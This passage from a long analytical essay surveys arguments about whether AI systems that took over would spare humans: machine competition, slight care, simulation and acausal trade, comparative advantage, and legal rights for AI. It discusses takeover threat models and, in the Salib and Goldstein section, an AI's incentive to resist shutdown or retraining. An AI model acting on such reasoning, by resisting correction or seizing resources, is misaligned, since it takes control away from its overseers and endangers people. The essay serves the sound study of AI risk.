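| 5. Preserving the original aims would take more control than any system can have | Asserted, with an illustration from the orbits of three bodies |
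| 6. Aims that favour growth gradually replace the original ones | Follows if steps 3 to 5 hold |
| 7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Petillo calls this uncontroversial and gives chip-making as an example |
| 8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Asserted as plausible; Petillo leaves the likelihood to other writers |
| 9. Machines eventually destroy all biological life | The conclusion |

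The argument depends almost entirely on its fifth step. In the three-body example, tiny errors in measuring the positions of three orbiting objects grow until any forecast of their paths is useless. An AI's effects on the world might be equally hard to predict. But preserving an aim doesn't always require an exact forecast, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting the weather. When a reader asked for a link to the proof of this step, a defender of the theory replied that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument.

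Another commenter pointed out that engineers already run complicated systems with low failure rates. They operate well below the systems' limits and build in backups, so small errors cancel out before they can build up. A defender replied that a Boeing Max lost a door in flight even though the company had tightened its controls after two crashes. That example shows that good controls sometimes fail, but not that failures must accumulate until they overwhelm the system, and flying has become far safer over the decades.

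Error-correcting codes can also make copying errors as rare as desired over any finite period, and selection cannot act without variation. Ellen replies that such codes work well for stored bits, but that in machines that keep learning and rebuilding themselves, it becomes unclear what counts as an error. This is a real difficulty, but it is far from a proof that no machine could overcome it.

The seventh step needs more argument than it gets. Making silicon wafers takes heat and chemicals that would kill a person, yet people work in the same buildings, because the equipment keeps the dangerous conditions inside. Ellen accepts that machines could control temperature and pressure locally, but says that innumerable other conditions, which she doesn't specify, would escape their control. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* reports Landry's argument that any barrier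 protecting living things would have to be perfect forever, because a single pinhole would let through a new machine "species" that consumed everything on the other side. This assumes that nothing could contain a small leak once it had begun.

It is easier to accept the weaker claim that selection among machines would do nothing to preserve the habitat, and might well damage it, if nobody protected it on purpose. But a powerful optimiser that wanted Earth to stay habitable would have centuries to notice the drift and correct it. One of Ellen's critics argued similarly that an AI with good aims and no rivals would foresee this danger and choose conditions on Earth deliberately.

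### Two rivals, one of which protects Earth

Christiano worries more about a faster kind of competition. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the machines' expansion by closer to a month than a year. Machines as a whole would lose almost nothing from this delay, because nearly all the resources of space would still be there. But a machine fighting an equal could gain a much larger share of everything by getting ahead by a couple of days. To win, it might take land and fuel from people or let its factories ruin the climate. Christiano considered such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, more likely than an AI's indifference.

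Suppose two rivals, A and B, start out equal and each doubles in size every T days. A protects the human habitat, which delays its growth by d days, and B does not. B will then be 2^(d/T) times as large as A, and they will eventually divide all the unclaimed resources in proportion to their size. The doubling times in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Doubling time | B's share if A loses 2 days | B's share if A loses 30 days |
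|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| 30 days | 51.2% | 66.7% |
| 10 days | 53.5% | 88.9% |
| 2 days | 66.7% | over 99.9% |

In a peaceful race, a lead of a couple of days would matter little unless the machines doubled in size within days. In a war it could matter much more, because a small advantage in weapons might decide who got everything. The gap also keeps widening if protecting Earth slows A's growth throughout. If B doubled every 30 days and A every 33, B would be twice A's size after 330 days and about a thousand times A's size after nine years.

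If both rivals protect the habitat, each gets half, a little later than it otherwise would. If neither does, each still gets half, but people die. Yet each gets a larger share by dropping the protection, whatever the other does. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each do what is best for themselves end up with a result that both like less than cooperation. Even if both rivals cared slightly about human survival and preferred the outcome in which both protect Earth, they could still race because they cared more about the share they stood to lose.

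War could also kill people more directly. Critch imagines two countries that each build an automated system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force. One malfunction then starts a war that kills everyone. Officers make the final decision in his story, but they don't prevent the war, because they have orders to retaliate and the system has given them false information. Christiano adds that weaker AIs might carry out threats against people to make them back down.

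### Agreements, or a single winner

Christiano doubts that competitive pressure in ordinary commerce would be strong enough to push people out. To adapt his example, suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on keeping people safe and well. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the generous owner's share will have fallen by only about a third when the whole economy is 10,000 times larger. Taxes and wars usually move far more wealth than that. Critch answers that ruthless firms' advantage would be too small to alarm regulators at any one time but would add up, and that other investors would copy those firms or buy into them. Christiano sees no reason why ruthless firms should have any advantage, since people who value human life can also invest for the future.

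Carl Shulman added that a handful of governments control most of the AI industry and could force it to slow down. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that everyone was about to die, the leaders would have strong personal reasons to act, much as they have had strong reasons to avoid nuclear war. This reply mostly applies before displacement, because afterwards only machines could enforce a limit.

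Machines could have good reason to agree on one. In the example of the two rivals, neither loses any of its share if both accept the same delay. But each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement, since secretly breaking it would bring a larger share. One commenter on Soares's post saw no reason to expect AIs to cooperate more easily than humans do, and experiments with groups of AI agents that share resources offer some early evidence about this.

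Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. A single winner would end the race, so it could wait a month. But an indifferent winner would still have reasons to use up the habitat, and a contest that rewarded ruthlessness might well produce such a winner. The fighting could also have ruined the climate before a winner emerged.

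Another commenter compared the situation to colonialism, in which European powers constantly fought one another and still conquered the people whose land they wanted. Peace between machines would not be enough to protect people either. Critch's three factory builders reach a peaceful settlement that includes no terms for keeping the planet habitable. To protect people, an agreement would need at least one party that wanted Earth to stay habitable and had something to offer the others. How much it would have to offer depends on what the others expected to gain from using up the habitat.

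## The case that slight care for humans would be enough to spare them

Some researchers think that a dominant AI would gain so little from using up the human habitat that even a very weak motive to spare people could outweigh it. Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman all hold versions of this view, and they reject the claim that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. They still worry about a takeover. Christiano puts the chance that one would kill billions of people at around 50%, and says he would find even 10% unacceptable.

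### A tiny gain and a weak motive

In a reply under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, mainly because the AI could then expand slightly sooner. Suppose the AI maximises U = V + wH, where V is the share of all reachable resources that it puts to its own use, and H is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. If sparing people uses up a billionth of those resources, the AI will spare them whenever w is greater than a billionth.

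Christiano reckons that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, so a billionth is about $100,000. Most societies would willingly spend far more than that on many minor goals. His examples include protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI with a faint preference for a world without humans, or for turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre, could act on it with as few resources as an AI that cared slightly for humans would need to spare them. Christiano therefore wanted Soares to discuss which small preferences an AI would have, since he thought these would matter more than the energy in the biosphere. He could imagine his own probability that an AI would care a little about humans falling to 50%, but not to 10%.

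Soares said he had not considered the question much, but he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it grows more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue what people actually want). He did not argue with high confidence against a small human future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo, but such outcomes matter little to him compared with losing the rest of the universe.

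Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, objected that most readers care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that telling them they will almost certainly die is misleading if it is false, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares replied that every plausible future he saw for humanity involved something he would count as death, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as death.

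### What training might leave behind

The simplest reason an AI might care about people is that its training happened to make it care. In a longer exchange with Soares, Christiano started from humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He estimated that humans would together devote much more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. This kindness evolved without anyone trying to produce it, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well. He saw no good reason to be confident that the result would be a million times less kind than humans are. Competition would also do little to remove kindness that takes almost no resources.

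A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs might instead pick up a norm of respecting the boundaries of beings that already exist. An AI with this norm would not try to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone, just as it would leave alone a planet of intelligent octopuses.

Soares doubts that a language model's kind words show that it cares, because a model that has learned to predict how a caring person sounds may understand human values without sharing them. Even if it did care about something, he expects that this would only correlate with human welfare, and that the correlation would break down once a superintelligence pursued it to an extreme. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky suggest that people's habit of picking up stray preferences may be a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and a tribal past. They may be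 right, but one species is too small a sample to show whether kindness towards the weak is rare or common among intelligent minds, so a probability near zero is as hard to defend as one near 100%.

An AI could also care about people and still never act on it. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one but prefer an extra galaxy to both, and a billionth of the reachable universe could amount to a galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to spend about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large these turn out to be. He thinks many people have this attitude, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone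 on a planet to gain a galaxy. His definition answers the objection, but it requires more than the phrase "slight care" suggests, so an AI may be less likely to meet it.

### Aliens who might pay

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive to trade with someone who did. As it spread through space, it could meet alien civilisations, or the machines that had replaced them, and some of these might offer resources in exchange for living humans. Greenblatt accepts that nearly all of them might have better uses for their resources, but keeping humans alive would take so few that a tiny fraction of interested buyers could be enough. Soares also finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens.

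Buyers may want different things, which complicates the argument. One of Greenblatt's critics compared it to Pascal's wager, the advice to believe in God because the possible reward is so great. That advice stops being useful if many possible gods demand different things. Some aliens might pay for humanity to be free and have its own star system. Others might want an untouched copy to study, or a pleasant zoo. Stored copies would suit most of these buyers, because the AI could use them later to rebuild people and even a replica of the solar system. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death. Even so, an AI that stored humans to sell later would have little reason to maintain the oceans and the air in the meantime.

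The aliens' kindness would also have to be unusually specific. Another commenter pointed out that they would have to regret losing these particular humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for it.

### Simulations and trade without contact

Greenblatt and Christiano also consider rewards from beings the AI will never meet. The usual starting point is the simulation argument. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of earlier periods, most minds that seem to live in those periods are actually simulated. Any such mind should therefore take seriously the possibility that it is simulated too.

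Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this into a plan. In the plan, humans somewhere build an AI that shares their aims and settle a large part of the universe. They use a small share of their resources to simulate many civilisations on the verge of building powerful AI, well enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world. If the simulated AI takes over and leaves people to live freely on their Earth, the humans running the simulation reward it with ten real planets. If it harms people, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations.

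Let p be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a test. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. An AI that wants as many planets as possible will spare people if 10p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were 1,000 planets, p would need to be only about 0.1%. The AI must also alter itself so that it can never harm people later, before it is advanced enough to work out whether it is in a test. After that it can conquer the rest of its universe.

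Acausal trade is a more general form of this bargain, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. Humans who had kept control of their world would set aside some planets for the goals of an AI that had taken over another world, because they predicted that it was sparing the humans there. The AI would spare those humans because it predicted that the humans in the other world would set aside the planets. The two worlds might be remote regions of a very large universe, or separate branches of history under some interpretations of quantum mechanics.

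A related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds. An agent may treat its own choice as evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere will choose, which gives it a reason to respect their values in the hope that they are respecting its own. Christiano thinks this could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares has thought the idea looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

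Soares's main worry about these trades is that humans who succeed may be too rare to offer enough in return. He suspects that the outcome is already almost settled. If humanity needed 75 separate quantum events to go its way, each with even odds, it would succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Even by giving up everything they had, the survivors could then hardly provide a single star for the losers. Matolcsi replies that the resources could equally come from branches that split off earlier, such as a more careful civilisation whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, provided it was similar enough to have the same idea.

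Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what each of the many possible AIs wanted, or that they would choose to spend their resources this way. Simulations largely solve the guessing problem, because the people running them can study each AI directly. Matolcsi responds to the doubt about willingness by promising to contribute if he lives to see such a future, and he thinks a few like-minded people could supply the resources needed.

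Matolcsi himself lists many weaknesses in the bargain. An AI might think of so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that no single group deserved its attention. It might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward. The bargain would also do little to restrain an AI during the takeover itself, when killing people might improve its chance of winning a whole universe. Matolcsi believes that we too are probably in a simulation, yet he tentatively concludes that this should not change how people act. He says an AI's situation is different because it would have a better idea of what its simulators wanted. Still, his own response shows how easily a reasoner can accept the simulation argument without changing its behaviour.

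### Uncertainty about who else is out there

Soon after a takeover, an AI might not know whether aliens exist, whether it is in a simulation, or what it will value after more thought. If killing everyone is irreversible and keeping people alive takes few resources, the AI has a reason to wait, even if it has no fondness for people and no agreement with anyone. Shulman raised a version of this argument when he mentioned uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond.

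But an uncertain AI would want to keep its options open using as few resources as possible, which it could do by scanning people's brains and storing the results. It would also learn more over time. If it became confident that nobody was watching or willing to compensate it, it would no longer have a reason to wait, unless it had already bound itself as Matolcsi proposes.

### Caring in the wrong way

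In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI with some human values is very different from an AI with all of them at a low weight, so care is not a single quantity that an AI might have a lot or a little of. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty, for instance, might repeat the same excellent day forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose, for the sake of argument, that one of an AI's millions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want", and that it spends a billionth of the universe on this. The AI would still have to interpret the phrase. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that nearly all living things count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences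 would also distort the result. They offer these outcomes as illustrations and expect the real one to be stranger.

Some of these futures would be grim but leave Earth habitable. People forced to live by the values of the 2020s forever would still have air, water and food. The examples are therefore stronger evidence that slight care would not give people a good future than that it would not keep them alive.

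Soares expects an AI that cared about something like humans to replace them, which is a more direct threat to their survival. Oliver Habryka, who joined Soares's exchange with Christiano, thinks that even an AI that began with ordinary kindness might come to see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. He speculated that a language model's ideal human might be a mind optimised for producing internet text, and such a mind would not need a breathable atmosphere.

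Christiano replied that people who try to help a creature usually notice if it hates what they are doing, and try something else. An AI that cared slightly about people's wishes would not have to work out their ideal future to realise that they did not want to die. He thought Soares and Habryka were assuming a strict impartiality between existing and possible beings that is common among utilitarians but rare elsewhere. The discussion made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep existing humans and alter them to suit its taste, rather than kill them.

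Greenblatt asked his critics a similar question. If humans found aliens who wanted to keep living on their planet, would they turn the aliens into computers for efficiency? He thought not. One commenter replied with the example of a planet whose inhabitants hope to build a machine that will turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would demand violent intervention, however strongly the inhabitants objected. People care about others' wishes but override those they find abhorrent enough, and an AI might find some human wishes abhorrent.

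### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction and a death toll of about half of humanity. Both estimates depend mostly on industrial expansion. He assumes that this expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent those deaths, and then estimates how likely the AIs are to have a motive that would prevent them.

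| Step | Greenblatt's guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% | |
| A small motive fails to protect people | 20% | 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% chance of protection |
| AIs may have a large motive (a 30% chance), which makes failure less likely | Failure falls to 15% | 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% chance of protection |
| AIs may not want to expand quickly | A small reduction in risk | The chance that industry kills a high fraction of people falls from 28% to about 25% |
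| Industry kills everyone | 15%, included in the 25% | |

A motive to spare humans counts as large here if the AIs are willing to spend more than a thousandth of all resources on people. A smaller motive could fail to protect people because the AIs were impatient, were competing with one another, or never acted on such a minor priority.

Greenblatt also gives a 4% chance that AIs would cause extinction because they actively wanted to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and a 5% chance that the takeover itself would cause extinction in cases where industry would not have. The three figures add up to 24%, or about 22% if the risks are independent, and he rounds the total to 25%.

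Industry kills about 30% of people on average. Half of that comes from the 15% chance of extinction, and the rest is split about equally between cases where a high fraction of people die and cases where fewer do. If industry has not already caused extinction, the takeover kills another 25% on average. Suppose active motives to kill add about 6%, a guess based on his 8% chance of mass deaths from this cause. The expected share of people who survive is then roughly 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.94, or about half.

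The chance of extinction depends mostly on the first number in the table. Greenblatt does not explain his 15% figure for extinction from industry, but it equals the chance he leaves for AIs having no motive to spare humans. If that is why he chose 15%, lowering the chance of a motive from 85% to 50% would raise the total risk of extinction to about 54%. Doubling the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction would add only about four percentage points, and doubling the chance of extinction from active motives would add about three.

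A commenter on the notes accepted the general reasoning but could not put the chance of any care above 10–15%, which would raise the risk of extinction to 86–91% in the same calculation. The commenter gave about 1% to preferences left over from training, because developers who could make an AI truly care about people would probably also have prevented the takeover. The commenter gave another 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history, and 5–10% to all kinds of trade with aliens combined.

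In a later reply to critics, Greenblatt split his estimate into two parts. He thought it about 35% likely that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give them enough incentive to do so, provided that they took acausal trade seriously and nobody paid more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one holding would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the conditions on trade lower the total further. Without trade, only the 35% remains, and the risk of extinction rises to about 68%. His fairly hopeful result depends more on payments from beings that nobody has observed than on AIs being kind.

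His estimates have moved both up and down. In comments under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later cut this to around 20%. In the reply to his critics he was more pessimistic, giving a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. Christiano has said that his answers to such questions might be 33% one day and 66% the next. Because these estimates are so unstable, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for predicting how many would die.

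### Saving people without saving the biosphere

Greenblatt's figures are for human deaths, but Earth could be ruined even if people survived in some form. He thinks that preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping humans only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to devote only enough resources for the copies could scan everyone, boil the oceans and still satisfy its preference for human survival. Christiano similarly thinks the possibility of people surviving only as stored copies is important if the AI would devote just a trillionth of its resources to kindness. If it would devote a billionth, he doubts that people would have to die at all.

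Keeping people alive takes matter that an AI seeking computing power could use for computers. One commenter allowed each person eight tonnes, including the surroundings needed for a minimally comfortable life. At a rough theoretical limit, that much matter could carry out about 10³⁹ operations per second, and the commenter equated one second of this to three billion years of work by all the computers that now exist. The commenter concluded that an AI would not keep people in biological form. This conclusion assumes that the AI would compare every kilogram with its best alternative use, which Greenblatt's slightly caring AI would not do.

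Earth's habitability would depend on what the AI cares about as well as how much it cares. An AI that wanted humans to survive could satisfy that preference with shelters or recordings. Respect for people's wishes would protect the habitat more directly, since most people want to go on living on a habitable Earth. Outside buyers could make the same distinction. Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, but only two if it killed their bodies and kept digital copies. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not really object to.

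## The case that trade and law would protect human living conditions

An optimiser that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone in order to trade with them. War uses up resources and risks defeat, whereas voluntary exchange benefits both sides. On this view, a powerful machine would usually respect people's property, including the land and water they depend on, because it would gain more from trading with them than from seizing what they own.

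### Comparative advantage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more efficient at producing everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the idea to a person and an AI that make hamburgers and cat videos, with energy as the only input.

| | Energy for one hamburger | Energy for one cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
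| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, because it makes each with less energy. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in videos. Suppose the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both would benefit from trading a video for any amount between one and four hamburgers.

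In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) used this reasoning to argue that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at every task. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. It still makes sense to hire the human, because using the AI as a doctor would mean losing $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would change this, because a richer economy would find ever more valuable uses for AI, and using it for anything else would always mean giving something up.

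The argument requires AI to run short of something that people don't need, such as computer chips, rather than energy or land. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, his new introduction made this condition much more prominent. He now described the main economic danger as AI taking the land and energy that people need, and called for laws to limit data centres. The essay also assumes that people own the AI and that most governments would step in before their citizens starved, neither of which people could rely on after displacement.

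### When the gains from trade are not enough to live on

In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by trading for a video that took the person 10,000 joules to make. If it could take those joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Ricardo's result shows that trading is better for the AI than having nothing to do with the person, but not that it is better than robbery. Yudkowsky made the same point about Europeans and Native Americans in a passage quoted in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

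People could also lose their livelihoods without being robbed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The market wage for a large share of human work could fall below subsistence even while comparative advantage still held.

Land illustrates the problem. A hectare of good farmland could grow maize or hold solar panels. In a fairly sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, so panels that covered the whole hectare and converted 20% of that light would supply an average of about 400 kilowatts of electricity. A good maize crop is about 10 tonnes a year. At 15 megajoules of food energy per kilogram, that is 150 billion joules a year, or an average of about 5 kilowatts.

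A person burns about 100 watts, so a hectare of maize could feed roughly 50 people if they ate all of it. Each person would need 200 square metres, on which solar panels could instead supply 8 kilowatts. To keep that plot on an open market, the person must pay as much rent as a machine would.

Suppose electricity is worth 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and owning and running the panels takes 3 cents of that. A machine could offer up to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour for the use of the land. Eight kilowatts comes to about 70,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the person would have to pay $1,400 a year in rent, before paying for water, housing or the work of growing the maize. If machines were willing to pay 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rent would be about $33,000.

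Wages might not rise enough to cover the cost of food. If a machine that draws 1 kilowatt could do a person's job, no employer would pay the person more than the machine's electricity and hardware cost. But feeding the person takes land that could supply 8 kilowatts. If energy were the scarce input, the wage wouldn't cover the food, but if chips were scarce instead, the hardware would be expensive and the person might earn a very good living.

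These figures are pessimistic in some respects. Real solar farms leave gaps between the rows of panels and supply closer to 100 kilowatts per hectare, which would cut the 8 kilowatts to 2. Hydrogen-fed bacteria could produce food on much less land than maize needs. A hectare of panels already produces far more value than a hectare of maize, yet most farmland still grows crops because demand for electricity is limited and the panels can go on poorer land. These conditions would protect farmland only until machine industry had filled the poorer land.

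Much therefore depends on which input stays scarce. Smith expects it to be chips. He cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time. But Rock's law describes factories that people build and run. A commenter on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* objects that an AI, unlike a person, does not have a fixed size. A person who wants to compute prime numbers has limited hours, and so gains by letting others grow the food. An AI that could build its own chip factories could add more of itself. The shortage of chips would then ease, and the remaining shortages would be of things people also need, such as land and energy.

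### Legal rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using law to make peace more profitable than war. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner has reason to shut down or retrain an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
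|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might not help, because the right benefits the AI at humans' expense and the AI may expect humans to withdraw it later. The right also works only for some payoffs. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to accept human control, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer controlling the AI to leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but 3,999 is not.

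Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a vaccine formula in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, each will have gained more than 5,000 points after 1,667 deals, more than either could gain from a successful attack.

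This calculation gives later gains the same value as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more deals. But no number of deals would be worth 5,000 to an agent that is impatient enough. For one deal a day to be worth that much, the AI would have to value a benefit a year away at about 80% or more of the same benefit now. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to strike too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would signal that humans intended to cooperate.

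Supporters of this view also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group could hurt the other and had something the other wanted.

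The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humanity but would risk a great deal by trying. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about an AI that could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from people. They accept that an AI might use its earnings to become that powerful. To prevent this, they would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. The proposal is therefore mostly a way to avoid displacement, and it offers much less to people who have already lost control.

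### A superintelligence that can ignore property rights

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight, is too strong for any government to punish, and wants zinc that people own. He argues that it might still not take everything.

If several superintelligences each controlled a territory, people could move to the one that took least. A single ruler would face no such competition, but it might hold back for the reason the economist Mancur Olson gave for human autocrats: a ruler who expects to stay in power has an interest in keeping the subjects productive. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything in the first period, and s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost the means or the will to produce. Let T be what it would collect in every period by taxing them.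 Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places now on one unit in the next period. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose an AI could either seize 100 from people now and 10 in each later period, or tax them 40 in every period. It would choose the tax as long as it valued income in the next period at least two-thirds as much as income in the current one. Thompson expects a machine that could last indefinitely to be patient. Even an AI with only one chance to rob people might pay them in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce more than they needed for themselves.

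Thompson concludes that people would lose everything only if they could not punish the AI, could not flee, and faced an impatient AI. He reasons similarly that a patient AI would keep pollution at a sustainable level. People ruled by such an AI might live as slaves, but they would have food and breathable air for as long as they needed these to work.

The formula depends on T being greater than s, meaning that the AI must gain more by taxing people than by using their land and materials without them. The maize field example suggests that this could easily be false. If the AI could earn more from panels than from a tax on farmers, s would be greater than T. Patience would not make taxation the better choice, because a patient AI would also value the centuries of electricity from the panels.

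Thompson expects people to remain productive enough because of comparative advantage. The AI would rather leave zinc mining to them and use its own computing power on something grander. Soares replies that a capable AI could turn people's atoms into a better trading partner. The AI could build machines that mine zinc without stopping to eat or sleep and that think faster than humans. But it would first need factories to build them. Until then, killing the workers would stop production, so trade could protect people for a while even if Soares is right.

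Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through its pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, if they could agree on terms and enforce them cheaply. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI doesn't rely on anything they produce.

### Cooperation and avoidance in nature

Another argument for peace draws on evolutionary biology and game theory. Creatures with conflicting interests rarely fight to extermination. Some settle into mutualism, which benefits both sides. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among them and their young. Biologists think the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. Salib and Goldstein give the example of small fish that safely enter predators' mouths to clean their teeth. Other animals avoid each other because fighting is dangerous,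 and most species ignore each other. A more capable AI would be better at conquest, but also better at finding ways to cooperate or keep its distance. On this argument, greater capability is therefore no reason to expect catastrophe more often than in nature.

The example of wolves and monkeys is a reminder that conflicting goals don't have to lead to war. But neither animal can build a better version of the other, whereas an AI might be able to build replacements for people. Greater capability can also remove almost all the danger of fighting, while an AI that avoids people still has to give up whatever it could have made from their land. Indifference is harmless only when the two sides need different things or have plenty of room, and a growing machine industry would have less and less room on Earth.

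People often argue that a superhuman AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) rejects the usual explanation that humans are too powerful for ants to have anything to offer them. Ants can do many things that people can't, such as working inside very small spaces, but nobody can tell them what to do or agree a price with them. An AI could easily talk to people, but it would have difficulty finding something it still needed them to do.

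### Power, property and institutions

Trade and law could protect people after displacement only if people and the AI were roughly equal in power, or at least able to hurt each other badly. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could hope to keep at most 2%.

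Two per cent might be enough to live on, but the AI could demand a new division whenever it grew stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep some bargaining power with a system that would wreck advanced chip production if an AI attacked. This threat would no longer deter the AI once it had factories that people could not reach.

People's assets would also need protection, which could reverse the result of the land example because rents that ruin tenants would enrich landowners. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, which would bring in $14,000 a year at $1,400 for each 200 square metres. But most people own no farmland, and those who do don't own the air above it. A machine could pay a fair price for every field it used and still heat the whole planet. Protecting the habitat would therefore require pollution laws as well as secure ownership, and the machines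 would have to obey them.

Those laws would have to last after people could no longer enforce them. Machines might keep them because they needed property rules among themselves. An AI that robbed people would show weaker AIs that it might rob them too, and any AI that might later face a stronger successor would have reason to support a rule that protects the weak. Yet human societies have often protected the property of some people while denying others any. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between slaveholders and treated the people they held as property. Machines could likewise limit their rules to parties that could retaliate, and people would be safe only if excluding them put the machines' own property claims at risk.

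## The case that the argument from instrumental convergence is too weak

People need protection from an optimiser only if it would try to take what they have. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting this. Several philosophers accept that resources are useful for many goals but doubt that we can infer much from this about what a powerful AI would do.

### From useful to catastrophic

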